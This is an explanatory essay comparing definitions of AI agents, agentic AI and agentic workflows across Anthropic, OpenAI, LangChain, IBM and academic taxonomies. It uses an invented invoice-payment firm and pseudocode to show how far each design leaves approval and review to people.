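# AI agents, agentic AI and agentic workflows: how they are defined and what each leaves to people

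## What the terms refer to and the questions that divide them

"AI agent", "agentic AI" and "agentic workflow" refer to software in which a language model carries out a task in several steps and acts on other systems, for example by searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. People use it to write code, shop, handle email and manage money.

None of the three terms has an agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers test these systems, point out that "agent" can mean a system that uses a tool, one that pursues a long objective on its own, or one that adapts its behaviour over time. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority (CNIL), counts around ten proposed definitions in a single report, the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. *Forms of LLM-Integrated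 Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses "AI agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, which includes an ordinary chatbot. It notes that other authors require tool use, planning or some control over the order of steps, so a chatbot may not qualify under their definitions.

Lassiter and Bent connect the confusion with a practical problem reported by Shome and colleagues (2026). Users in that study were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was, and some misjudged when they had to take over.

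### The model, the tool call and the loop

A language model is a statistical program, trained on very large amounts of data, that responds to text with words that are probable given that training. By itself it can only produce text. The first version of ChatGPT, from November 2022, was a language model without outside tools, as Darous recounts. OpenAI added web browsing in March 2023 and support for the Model Context Protocol in June 2025. The protocol, from the AI company Anthropic, is a common format through which a model can work with many outside applications.

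A tool call is a model's request that other software do something, such as search a database or send a payment. The developer first adds a description of each available tool to the model's input, including what the tool does and what details it needs. When the model's output contains a request in the right form, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model doesn't access the database or the bank account directly, and the program can hold a request back. A person can therefore step in before the tool runs, and Darous notes that some actions need the user's approval.

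The model receives the result as input and produces its next output, which may be another tool call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the surrounding program stops it. Saying that a model "chooses" a step is shorthand for saying that the text it produces determines which software runs next.

Many systems use a language model and tools without letting the model choose the next step. A programmer can write the whole sequence beforehand and call on the model only for the work inside a step, such as reading a scanned letter. The disputed terms do not reliably separate these cases, so two neutral labels are useful. A system is code-directed if code written in advance determines which step comes next, and model-directed if a language model chooses the next step while the system runs.

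### "Agent" before language models

Computer scientists have written about agents since the 1970s, according to Lassiter and Bent. In an earlier paper, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Bent writes that use of the word exploded in the 1990s and finds no consensus on its meaning even in the early days.

Present-day writers still go back to Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, who met the same difficulty. They reported a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that "what is an agent?" embarrasses researchers on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses researchers on AI. They did not think the disagreement need be fatal, because people can build useful things without settling their vocabulary, but they warned that "agent" might turn into a "noise" term. So they separated a weak notion of agency from a stronger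 one. On the weak notion an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- **autonomy:** it operates without the direct intervention of people or others, and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- **social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some shared language;
- **reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
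- **pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does more than respond.

Under the stronger notion, common among AI researchers, the system's designers also describe or build it using concepts normally applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

The weak notion does not require a language model, and the agents of that period had none. Darous gives robot vacuum cleaners and video-game characters as examples of these older agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats the language-model agent as a third type, after agents that followed hand-written rules and agents that learned from a reward signal. The rule-based agents failed in situations their rules did not cover. Those that learned from rewards did well on specific control tasks but usually could not generalise. A language model applies broad knowledge from its training text to tasks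 it was not trained for, so developers focus on writing prompts, providing tools and coordinating steps.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, concludes that "agentic AI" is often a buzzword for what his field has long called agents, and that newcomers risk repeating work already done. He has a case on the definitions. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their article with imagined scenes, including one in which a digital assistant learns that its owner's conference paper has been accepted and, without being asked, consults databases and returns with the cheapest travel options. The same description could be used for a product today. The new part is the general-purpose model that picks the steps, which the older terms allow but do not require.

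The 1995 definition of "autonomy" has two conditions. An autonomous system works without direct human intervention, and it has some control over its own actions. The first condition is about human involvement and the second is about what inside the system determines its next action, so a system can meet either without the other.

### How "agentic" arrived

The adjective "agentic" is older than its use for software. Merriam-Webster's *agentic*, a dictionary entry from January 2025, records it in nineteenth-century chemistry and then in the social sciences of the later twentieth century, where it took on two nearly opposite meanings. In work influenced by the psychologist David Bakan, it describes self-assertive behaviour aimed at individual achievement. Stanley Milgram used it for the state in which people feel compelled to act on behalf of an authority. Botti dates the first uses to the social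 psychology of the 1970s and credits Albert Bandura's 1986 book with making the word popular. That date conflicts with the chemical uses in the dictionary, though it may well be right for psychology.

Merriam-Webster dates the use of "agentic" for AI to the 2010s and its prominence to 2024. That makes it hard to accept an interviewer's claim, in Bain's *Winning in the Agentic Era* (2026), that the computer scientist Andrew Ng coined the word. Ng's own account in the interview is more modest, saying only that he wanted one word for systems that ranged from slightly to highly autonomous. In an earlier letter to his readers, *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*, he explained that calling a system an "agent" requires a yes-or-no decision, whereas a system can be "agentic" to different degrees. He also encouraged newcomers to begin with simple "agentic workflows". Darous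 reports that Google searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" rose sharply soon after, from November 2024.

### In command, in the loop, on the loop

A separate vocabulary describes what people do around such systems. An influential version dates from April 2019, when *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's expert group, named three approaches to human oversight. The Commission's accompanying *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defined all three in a footnote.

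A human is *in the loop* when they take part in the decision before the action takes effect. The Commission defined this more strictly, as human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. A human is *on the loop* when they supervise the system as it acts and can step in. The Commission also included intervention during the system's design in this category. *Human in command* means that people oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) lists a further arrangement, *human out of the loop*, for systems that run without direct human input or intervention.

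The meanings of these terms also vary. At a London conference in September 2026, reported by Mondaq, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "human in command" for an arrangement in which the agent prepares the work, such as negotiating a contract, but takes no binding action until a person signs it off. Under the definitions above, that is a human in the loop. A firm that promises to keep "a human in command" may therefore mean that someone approves each contract, or only that management can switch the system off.

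A *checkpoint* is a planned point at which the system stops until a person approves, edits or refuses. An *exception trigger* is a condition under which a case goes to a person, while other cases proceed without one. *Autonomy* is how far a system proceeds without a person's instruction or approval. It differs from capability, since a firm can require a checkpoint at every step for a very capable model or let a poor one run unattended.

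### An invented example: 1,000 invoices

A hypothetical firm pays 1,000 supplier invoices a month (all its figures are invented). It could build its payment software in five ways.

| Version | What chooses the next step | When a person must agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Program code | Before every payment |
| B | Program code | Only for exceptions |
| C | The model | Before every payment |
| D | The model | Only for exceptions |
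| E | Several agents under a coordinating model | Only for exceptions |

In version A, a language model reads each invoice and extracts the supplier, the amount and the order number. Program code then looks up the order, compares the amounts, checks the supplier's bank details and presents the payment to an employee, always in that sequence. Version B runs the same sequence, but the code pays by itself unless the amount differs from the order, the bank details have changed, or the sum exceeds a limit. If 50 of 1,000 invoices a month meet one of these exception triggers, the employee sees those 50, and the code pays the other 950 without anyone seeing them.

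In version C, the model receives a set of tools and the goal of settling each invoice the firm owes. It chooses which records to consult, in what order, and whether to write to the supplier. The surrounding software holds every payment until the employee approves it. Version D gives the model the same freedom and applies version B's exception triggers. Version E turns version D into a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide a task and pass results to one another. One agent might read the invoices, another match them with orders, and a third write to suppliers, while a coordinating model assigns the work.

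Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for €5,200 for an order of €5,000. In version A, the code detects the difference but has no step for finding the reason, so the employee receives an unexplained discrepancy. In version C, the model can search the firm's correspondence, find that the supplier had announced a €200 freight charge, and attach that message to its payment request. In both versions, an employee still decides whether to pay the €5,200.

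Who chooses the next step is therefore a separate question from when a person must agree. In version C a model directs the work, but a person still gives 1,000 approvals, as in version A. Version B follows the same sequence of steps as A with only 50 approvals. Systems with several agents also differ in how much they leave to people. As Darous observes, a user can call up each agent by hand and carry the results from one to the next, or the agents can coordinate with no one in between.

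This independence lets a firm build any of the combinations, but an approval is not necessarily worth the same in each. The employee in version A knows which checks came before the payment, because they never vary. In version C they may vary from invoice to invoice, so the employee has to find out. The checkpoint in version C also covers only payments, so a message to a supplier goes out without anyone's consent unless the firm adds a second checkpoint. Whether the employee is "in the loop" by the Commission's strict wording then depends on whether a decision cycle is each payment or each step the model chooses on the way to it. Similarly, in versions B and D, a person is "on the loop" for the 950 routine payments only if someone watches them and can stop them.

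The competing definitions draw the line between these versions in different places. One group is based on whether program code or the model chooses the next step, and the large AI laboratories' definitions mainly concern this distinction. "Agentic AI" has three competing meanings: several agents working together, a class of technology, and a way of deploying it. Other writers use scales instead of a yes-or-no test, some for the system's agency and some for the person's role. Regulators have also written definitions, which affect what the law requires of the people in charge.

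## Definitions by who chooses the next step: program code or the model

Engineers who build these systems usually define an agent by what determines its next step. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang give a widely cited version in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), a post that divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In a *workflow*, language models and tools run "through predefined code paths", while in an *agent*, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Versions A and B of the invoice software are code-directed and so count as workflows, while the model-directed versions C and D are agents.

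On this view, a system needs more than tools to be an agent. Both kinds of system are built from what Schluntz and Zhang call an "augmented LLM", a large language model (LLM) with access to search, tools and memory. The software developer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", had seen people use the word for a model that only had tools. That use had never felt right to him, so he welcomed "augmented LLM" as a separate term in a note also titled *Building effective agents*.

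### Why engineers draw the line here

A programmer can classify most systems by reading the code to see whether a line of the program or the model's output determines what happens after the order lookup. Nobody has to judge whether the system is intelligent, or independent enough to be called an agent. Switching to a better model does not change the system's class.

The distinction also lets an engineer predict roughly how a system will behave. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are predictable and consistent, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can know the number of steps beforehand. Agents cost more to run, and their errors can compound. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and nothing corrects them. Ten steps then all go right in about 82% of runs, and thirty steps in about 55%. A fixed chain of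 the same length has the same odds, but its programmer knows its length and where to put a check. An agent may take thirty steps where the programmer expected ten, though it may also notice and repair its own mistakes.

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building such systems, reached much the same view. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) writes that a system becomes less predictable as the model decides more. He adds that predictability and reliability are closely related in practice but not the same. Nearly all the systems he sees in production combine workflows with agents, so it is often useful to ask which parts of a system the model directs.

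The distinction has spread beyond the companies that sell models. *Building Effective Agents*, part of the documentation for the programming framework Spring AI, adopts it along with Anthropic's diagrams. The evidence behind it is practitioners' experience. Anthropic draws on its work with dozens of teams but gives no failure rates for workflows and agents on the same task. It mainly advises starting with the simplest solution, often a single model call, although other advice would sell more model usage.

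### Five workflow patterns and the agent loop

Anthropic describes five common patterns for workflows, and they leave very different amounts to the model.

In *prompt chaining*, each model call works on the output of the call before it. For example, one call writes an outline, the code checks that the outline meets certain criteria, and another call writes the document. The programmer accepts a slower answer to get a more accurate one, since each call has an easier job.

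*Parallelization* runs several model calls at once and combines their outputs in code. The calls can handle different parts of a task, as when one model answers a customer while another screens the message for inappropriate content. They can also repeat the same task, with the code counting their answers as votes. For example, several calls with different prompts might check a program for security flaws, and the programmer decides how many must report a problem before the code raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more flaws but also produces more false alarms.

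The model doesn't affect the order of the steps in either of these, but it does in *routing*. A model, or an older kind of classifier, sorts each input, and the code sends it down the matching branch. For example, a refund request goes down a different branch from a technical question. The programmer has written every branch, but the model's output determines which one runs.

The *evaluator-optimizer* pattern is a loop in which one model call produces a draft, another criticises it, and the first tries again. Anthropic suggests it for literary translation, and for research tasks in which the evaluator decides whether further searches are worthwhile. The model's output therefore determines how often the loop repeats.

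The *orchestrator-workers* pattern fixes the least in advance. A central model breaks a task into subtasks, passes them to other model calls and combines the results. It resembles parallelization, except that nobody defines the subtasks beforehand. Anthropic's example is changing a computer program, where the number of files to edit and the changes each one needs depend on the request.

Version B of the invoice software is a short prompt chain with a check in the middle:

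```
details = model("extract supplier, amount and order number", invoice)
order   = look_up_order(details.order_number)

if amounts_match(details, order)
   and bank_details_unchanged(details)
   and details.amount <= limit:
       pay(details)
else:
       note = model("describe what does not match", details, order)
       send_to_employee(invoice, note)
```

The code calls the model twice, to read the invoice and to write a note for the employee, and does everything else itself. Anyone reading the code can see that no payment happens before the order lookup and the bank check.

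An agent in Anthropic's sense starts with a command or a conversation. It then plans and works by itself, using the results of its tool calls to assess its progress. It can pause for a person at a checkpoint or when it gets stuck, and developers often add a stopping condition such as a maximum number of rounds. Schluntz and Zhang note that the program behind all this is often simple. Version C might look like this:

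```
history = [goal, tool_descriptions, invoice]

repeat up to 10 times:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    if output.tool == "pay" and employee_refuses(output):
        result = "payment refused"
    else:
        result = run_tool(output)
    add output and result to history

send_to_employee(history)
```

No line of this program requires the order lookup to come before the payment. The model may do the lookup first, and a sensible instruction in the goal makes that likely, but the program would run just as well if it didn't. The programmer still controls the limit of ten rounds and the employee's right to refuse a payment. Even a model-directed system runs inside ordinary code, so anything people want to guarantee about it has to be written into that code.

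### What people can review before launch

Suppose the firm's code-directed software has three routes, for goods, services and credit notes. Before launch, an employee can read all three, test each with sample invoices, and object if one pays before checking the bank details. That review remains valid until somebody changes the code. It covers the order of the steps but not the model's work within them, so the software can still misread €5,200 as €2,500 on an approved route.

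Now give the agent five tools: look up an order, check bank details, search the correspondence, write to the supplier, and pay. If it makes ten tool calls and can choose any tool each time, the number of possible sequences is 5 × 5 × … × 5, or

5^10 = 9,765,625.

Someone reading one sequence a minute, without sleeping, would need more than 18 years to read them all. If the model may also stop after any number of calls from one to ten, the total rises to 12,207,030. These counts exclude differences in what the model puts into each call, such as the amount of a payment or the wording of an email.

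The practical difficulty is somewhat smaller than the figure suggests, because many of the sequences are harmless variations on each other and a competent model will never produce most of them. But the employee can't tell from the code which ones the model will produce. A few hundred test runs show what it usually does, but not the rare sequences, including any that a strange invoice might set off.

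People therefore have to review the model's choices at run time, by approving particular actions or reading the record of what it did, or else limit what the tools permit. If only one of the five tools can send money, 8,717,049 of the ten-step sequences contain at least one payment, and a single rule on that tool applies to all of them. The firm could cap each payment at €500, or have the code refuse to pay until the record contains an order lookup and a bank check. The second rule restores the most important part of version B's fixed order. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly recommends rating each tool's risk based on questions such as whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake.

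Programmers can also fix which steps may follow which and let the model choose among them. Chase says that in LangGraph, LangChain's own product, developers lay out the steps and the connections between them, but the path can still vary from run to run. A person can review these connections before launch and check, for instance, that payment can only follow the bank check, even though they can't list every path.

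In 2025, OpenAI and Chase publicly disagreed about how much of an agent's path developers should define in advance. OpenAI argued in its guide that defining every branch and loop beforehand becomes cumbersome as work grows more dynamic. Chase called parts of the guide misguided. Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph* describes two camps, one that wants the big model to "take the wheel" and one that wants to write code. OpenAI and Chase's company, LangChain, each offer software that suits their side of the argument. Chase conceded that a simple loop of tool calls can be enough when a developer has trained the model on the particular task, citing OpenAI's Deep Research. He expected most firms to keep combining steps set by code with steps chosen by the model, because their tasks are too specific for that kind of training.

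### How OpenAI, LangChain and Willison define an agent

OpenAI gives two slightly different definitions of agents. *New tools for building agents* (2025) describes them as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users", and OpenAI's practical guide and its developer page, *Agents*, use nearly the same wording. The guide adds the requirement that a language model control how the work proceeds, which excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers. By this definition, an agent's model manages the steps, recognises when the work is complete, selects tools according to the situation, and can stop and return control to the user after a failure.

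Chase finds the short definition too vague to be useful, and thinks OpenAI basically means what Anthropic means, a model calling tools in a loop. That seems right for the guide's test. But the short definition differs because "independently" concerns the person as well as the program. In version C the model directs all the work, so the system passes the test, but it can't pay any invoice without an employee's approval. It is unclear whether it accomplishes its task independently. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* has a third wording, in which an agent can "plan, decide, and act independently" within guardrails that humans set. This wording allows for limits, but leaves unclear whether an agent that needs approval before every payment is acting independently within a guardrail or not acting independently at all.

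In LangChain's *What is an agent?*, from June 2024, Harrison Chase defined an agent as a system that uses an LLM "to decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which its steps run. The definition does not mention people. LangChain's later article *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) repeats it almost word for word and explains that a system becomes an agent when the model chooses the next step instead of only producing text within a sequence fixed by code. This is wider than Anthropic's definition, because a single choice by the model may be enough to make a system an agent.

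Willison once asked his Twitter followers to define "agent" and received 211 definitions, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. By September 2025 he had settled on one, which he gives in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop is the one in the pseudocode above, and the definition includes a goal because the loop has to end at some point. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some products one model sets the goal for another. A sub-agent of this kind may follow instructions that no person has read.

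Anthropic was already using the formula in May 2025. Willison's collection of definitions, *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, includes one from a company workshop that month, where Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined agents as "models using tools in a loop". The definition is short, easy to check and broad. A reader of Willison's newsletter pointed out that an ordinary chatbot also qualifies, because it may run several searches in a loop when someone asks for restaurant recommendations. Willison could accept this, but the word "agent" would then imply nothing about stakes, since a restaurant search and an unattended payment system both meet the definition.

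Willison was less accepting of people who use "agent" to mean a replacement for human staff. In 2025 he called such agents science fiction, a judgement about what models could do at the time. He also objected that software, unlike a human employee, can't take responsibility for its actions, and that objection doesn't depend on how good the models are. The following month, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that working agents would take about a decade. Willison, who had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, found that Karpathy was using the word for something like an employee or an intern. By Willison's account, coding agents that run tools in a loop already existed.

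### The rival meanings of "agentic workflow"

The term "agentic workflow" can mean nearly opposite things, depending on how "workflow" is defined. IBM's *What are agentic workflows?* describes processes in which autonomous agents make decisions and act with minimal human intervention, and adds that a workflow without an AI agent is not agentic. IBM also says that an agent works partly by "designing its workflow". Salesforce's *What Are Agentic Workflows?* likewise describes structured processes in which AI agents make decisions with minimal human input. Both companies contrast this with automation that follows fixed rules. Anthropic's 2024 definitions, however, use "workflow" for a system that follows a predefined path and "agent" for the alternative.

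IBM illustrates agentic workflows with the example of an employee whose wifi has failed. A rule-based chatbot goes through a fixed decision tree and passes the case to human support if that doesn't help. In the agentic workflow, the software asks follow-up questions, tests the router or reads the network logs depending on the answers, and tries something else if the first fix fails. Unsolved cases still go to a person, who now receives a report of the attempted fixes. Human support enters later than with the chatbot, and by then the software may have run scripts and reset settings on the employee's device.

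Unlike Anthropic, IBM and Salesforce also include the person's role in their definitions. Taken literally, "minimal human intervention" would exclude version C, with its 1,000 approvals a month. IBM probably does not intend that, since it lists a human in the loop among the useful components of an agentic workflow. The wording may be partly due to both pages leading to products. OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, such as booking a restaurant table. In that usage, agents carry out workflows and are not an alternative to them.

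Andrew Ng, who helped popularize the phrase "agentic workflows", used it more loosely than any of them. In a March 20 letter in The Batch (2024), he predicted that "AI agent workflows" would drive massive progress that year. The newsletter Build Mode quoted the sentence with "agentic workflows" instead. Ng meant that a model should work on a text repeatedly, as a writer does, rather than produce it in one pass. It might plan an outline, decide whether to search the web, write a draft, look for weak arguments and revise.

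His evidence came from HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. In published results that his team collected, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems in a single pass, and the stronger GPT-4 solved 67.0%. With an iterative agent workflow, GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1%. These models are old and the last figure is a best case, but the gap was large enough to explain the enthusiasm. The results suggest that iteration helps, but they don't show whether code or the model should choose the order of the steps, because a programmer can write a loop of drafting and revising in advance.

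Ng's phrase "agentic workflows" covered both systems in which program code chooses the next step and systems in which the model does. He listed four design patterns, which were reflection (the model examines its own work), tool use, planning, and collaboration between several agents. Reflection can follow a fixed script, but in planning, he explained in an April letter, also in The Batch, the model decides which steps to carry out and in what order. By June he was writing of a "gray zone" between a single prompt, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans and works through many steps on its own. OneOffTech's *AI Agents and agentic systems* quotes this passage. Ng's "agentic workflows" are thus close to Anthropic's "agentic systems", its name for the whole class, while IBM's "agentic workflows" are closer to Anthropic's agents.

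Anthropic's usage has since shifted. Its later and longer guide for businesses, *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the contrast between predefined code paths and agents with dynamic control. But it now uses "agentic workflows" for structures that connect agents to one another, and calls these structures "predefined and static". In one example, a request for data analysis goes to an agent that defines the task, then to one that prepares the data, and then to one that runs the analysis. The results either go out automatically or wait for a senior data scientist. A person can review the order of the hand-offs before launch, but what each agent does during its stage is open in the same way as version C.

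The guide is inconsistent about this. Anthropic also allows "AI-driven routing" inside its sequential workflows, with models deciding the control flow. It praises a customer, the automation company Tines, for "agentic workflow systems" whose agents handle the workflow's logic while it runs. This is IBM's sense of the phrase, and it is hard to reconcile with "static". So the 2024 distinction remains, but when Anthropic calls something a "workflow", code no longer necessarily chooses every step.

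Anthropic's advice on control has also changed. It now suggests either a sequential workflow or a single agent where a firm needs high control, as with financial transactions. It argues that one agent with clear criteria is easier to audit than several that collaborated on a decision. That is plausible, but a single agent is still harder to review than a workflow, since one agent with five tools already has the 9,765,625 possible sequences.

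### Two hard cases: a router and an evaluator

Suppose a model reads each incoming invoice and returns one word, "goods", "services" or "credit", and the code starts the matching route. The model has chosen the next step, but Anthropic classes routing as a workflow. Under LangChain's definition, the router is an agent, though Chase admitted in 2024 that this was not what people usually expect of an agent. Ou also includes it, at the low end of a spectrum.

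OpenAI's guide can support either answer on whether a model that classifies its input is an agent. It doesn't count a sentiment classifier as one, but its examples include a "triage agent" that reads a customer's message and hands the conversation to the right specialist, which is also a kind of classification. The difference is what the surrounding program does with the model's output. The model controls nothing if the program only files the label, but the same model with the same prompt is directing the work, at least for that moment, if the program uses the label to start one of three processes.

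Anthropic's answer best fits the person's position here. The router can choose from only three routes, so an employee can review all of them. The remaining risk is that a credit note is sent down the route for goods. The firm can estimate how often this happens by running the classifier on old invoices that staff have already sorted.

The evaluator is harder to classify. When it judges a translation and the programmer allows at most five rounds, there are five possible sequences, which differ only in their number of rounds. Without a maximum, the number of rounds is unlimited, but each still consists of a draft and a critique, and nothing happens outside the system until the end. In the research version, the evaluator decides whether to search again, and the searches are tool calls. Anthropic classes both versions as workflows. Chase calls a step that decides whether to continue or finish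 a "state machine", which he considers more agentic than a router. By Willison's definition, the translator is probably not an agent, since it uses no tools, but the research system runs tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. Anthropic's staff use almost the same definition, so the research system looks like an agent by their definition even though Anthropic presents it as an example of a workflow.

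The same doubt applies more strongly to the orchestrator. OpenAI classes a nearly identical design, a "manager" that calls specialised agents as tools, as a multi-agent system, and Anthropic's later guide classes orchestrators the same way. The label may matter little if the workers only search and summarise. It matters more if they can edit files or send payments, because calling the design a workflow would suggest more prior review than is possible when nobody can list the subtasks before launch. The label helps even less when a model writes the workflow's code.

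The engineers' test of whether program code or the model chooses the next step is sound but incomplete. It should also cover how many options the model has and what each one can do. The model chooses the next step both when it picks one of three reviewed routes and when it picks any of five tools ten times in a row. The invoice firm can accept an evaluator that decides how often to repeat a search, provided that someone has set a maximum and the loop cannot use the payment tool.

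## Three meanings of "agentic AI": several agents, a class of technology, a way of deploying

The engineers' definitions classify a system by what chooses its next step. Writers who separate "agentic AI" from "AI agents" usually draw a different distinction, but they disagree on what it is. Some use "agentic AI" to mean several agents working together. Others mean the technology in general, with each agent as an instance of it. Still others mean a way of deploying a model, in which a firm permits it to act instead of only answering. At the invoice firm, only version E is agentic AI in the multi-agent sense, while versions C, D and E all qualify in the technology sense. In the deployment sense, the firm's model becomes agentic AI when someone connects it to the payment tool.

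### Several agents working together

*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) describes the multi-agent sense in detail. It defines an AI agent as software that pursues a goal within a bounded digital environment. Such an agent handles a narrow task, needs little or no intervention once deployed, and adapts somewhat to changes in its input. The paper defines agentic AI as a system of several such agents that share a more complex goal. Planning agents break that goal into subtasks, a central coordinator or an agreed protocol distributes the subtasks, and the agents exchange messages and keep a shared memory.

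In their example of a house, a smart thermostat is an AI agent because it only keeps the temperature its owner has set. This is an odd choice, since they otherwise describe AI agents as systems built on language or image models. In the agentic version, separate agents handle weather forecasts, energy prices, security and the family's schedule. The forecasting agent might warn of a heatwave, and the energy agent would then use solar power to cool the house before electricity prices peak.

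Sapkota and colleagues compare the two categories on five dimensions:

| Dimension | AI agent | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Performs a specific task with outside tools | Runs a whole process towards a broader goal |
| Architecture | One language model with tools | Several agents with some form of coordination |
| Mechanism | Tool calls | Messages between agents |
| Scope | A single, defined task | A goal with many parts |
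| Autonomy | Medium: uses tools by itself | High: manages the entire process |

The last row matters most for human involvement, but it is the least well supported. Another of their comparisons gives AI agents "high autonomy within specific tasks" and agentic AI a "broad" level of autonomy, which is a difference in how much the system covers. A thermostat can run for years without anyone's approval and still control only the temperature, while a system that runs the whole house could ask the owner before every purchase of electricity. Ranking AI agents as "medium" and agentic AI as "high" treats this difference in breadth as a difference in independence from people, which nothing in the taxonomy justifies.

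The examples don't follow the definition closely either. Sapkota and colleagues list Auto-GPT and Voyager as agentic AI, but OpenAI's Operator and the Manus agent as AI agents. They describe Auto-GPT as a program that divides a goal into subtasks, carries them out with tools and corrects itself, and Voyager as one that sets its own subgoals in the game Minecraft. Neither description mentions a second agent. Elsewhere in the article, they use Auto-GPT as an example of an AI agent. They also place MetaGPT, which gives different agents roles such as coder and tester, in both categories. The sorting seems to depend at least as much on how much planning a system does as on how many agents it has.

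The taxonomy has still been influential, and software vendors draw a similar line. *Agentic AI vs. AI Agents*, a page from the business software company Workday, says AI agents "do not decide between alternatives". They follow instructions exactly and pause when something requires judgment, while agentic AI determines what should happen next. This almost reverses Anthropic's vocabulary. Workday's "AI agent" resembles a component of Anthropic's "workflow", and its "agentic AI" does the job of Anthropic's "agent".

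The French research institute Inria (2026), which cites Sapkota and colleagues among others, concludes that all the definitions it reviews share two features: some autonomy in pursuing a goal, and coordinated collaboration between several agents. Not every definition in the wider literature requires several agents, since Anthropic's "agentic systems" include a single model that calls tools. Dignum and Dignum (2025), by contrast, criticize most discussion of agentic AI in *Agentifying Agentic AI* for considering only one agent at a time. In their view, true agency emerges only in relation to others.

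### Two revisions of the taxonomy

In *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, Milosevic and Rabhi (2026) split Sapkota and colleagues' "agentic AI" into two tiers. They reserve "agentic AI" for a single system that pursues goals and changes its plan as results come in. They call a group of participants working together, including people, an "agentic community". Below both tiers is the "LLM agent", which performs an assigned task such as checking data or converting a file.

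The split depends on a distinction between autonomy and agency. A system has autonomy if it can operate without constant supervision, and agency if it also has goals, intentions and the ability to adapt. A file converter that runs unattended would have autonomy but not agency. On this view, Auto-GPT can be agentic AI without working with other agents, which resolves the awkwardness in the earlier lists. Of the 46 design patterns in Milosevic and Rabhi's catalogue, 22 belong to agentic AI in this single-system sense, 13 to communities and 11 to LLM agents.

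But agency is harder to check than the number of agents. Milosevic and Rabhi write that agentic AI determines which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them. Their prime example is ReAct, a loop like version C's in which the model also writes out its reasoning before each action. The model in such a loop chooses its actions but need not choose its goal, and in version C the firm has set the goal. So version C is agentic AI if working like ReAct is enough, but not if the system has to set its own goals.

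Their treatment of people is a bigger change. Agentic communities, the most complex tier in their scheme, give people the most explicit place. Either software or a person can fill a role, and people serve as experts, approvers, exception handlers and supervisors. Formal tokens record each participant's obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and who delegated them to whom. Some communities may run without a person taking part directly, but Milosevic and Rabhi require that every action be traceable to a responsible party.

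*Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 articles, instead defines agentic AI as a group of agents under a central coordinator that solves complex problems with minimal human intervention. It describes agents based on language models, by contrast, as reactive tool users that "require constant human correction".

That description fits a chatbot. An article in Communications of the ACM similarly calls a "plain LLM agent" largely reactive, because it waits for a prompt and then responds, and compares it with the chatbots most people know. But the description does not fit a single model that calls tools in a loop. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that receives a high-level goal as text, then plans and acts on its own. In 2025, Sapkota and colleagues already listed OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports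 from hundreds of sources, as an example of an ordinary AI agent. A single coding agent can now work for hours on one instruction, running a program's tests and fixing the failures.

The claim that single agents need constant correction is out of date as a general description. A single agent can work for a long time and still produce code that a person has to fix, but this correction comes after the work, and code from ten agents may need it just as much.

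The review's method may explain part of the problem. Haque and colleagues searched for articles published from 2021 to 2025 and removed those that dealt exclusively with AI agents, so they had less evidence about the systems they criticise. Their comparison table is also milder than their text. In the table, people are involved with an AI agent for each new task, and with agentic AI "only for exceptions". And since the agentic systems they describe also run on language models, those systems would need constant correction too, unless the agents could reliably correct one another. Haque and colleagues propose that agents criticise each other's work, but whether this replaces a person has to be tested and can't be part of a definition.

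### Agentic AI as a technology

Amazon's Swami Sivasubramanian uses "agentic AI" to mean a technology, as people do with "the cloud", rather than a particular group of agents. He told a reporter that it would be among the biggest transformations since the beginning of the cloud (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025), referring to systems that can take a high-level goal, break it into steps and act on them. In this sense, an AI agent is one product of the technology, and a firm with a single agent already uses agentic AI.

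Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, use "agentic AI" for a class of financial systems. Collaboration between agents is one of the class's five characteristics, alongside autonomy, reasoning and planning, adaptability, and the pursuit of long-term goals. They exclude trading algorithms that execute a fixed strategy. Their agentic trading system would monitor markets, adapt its strategy to changing conditions and keep risks within limits, while human managers set the portfolio's objectives.

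The same survey describes these systems as acting both "with minimal human intervention" and "semi-autonomously under human oversight". Both descriptions can be true if a few people supervise many trades. But a bank that relied on only one of them would make different hiring decisions depending on which it chose.

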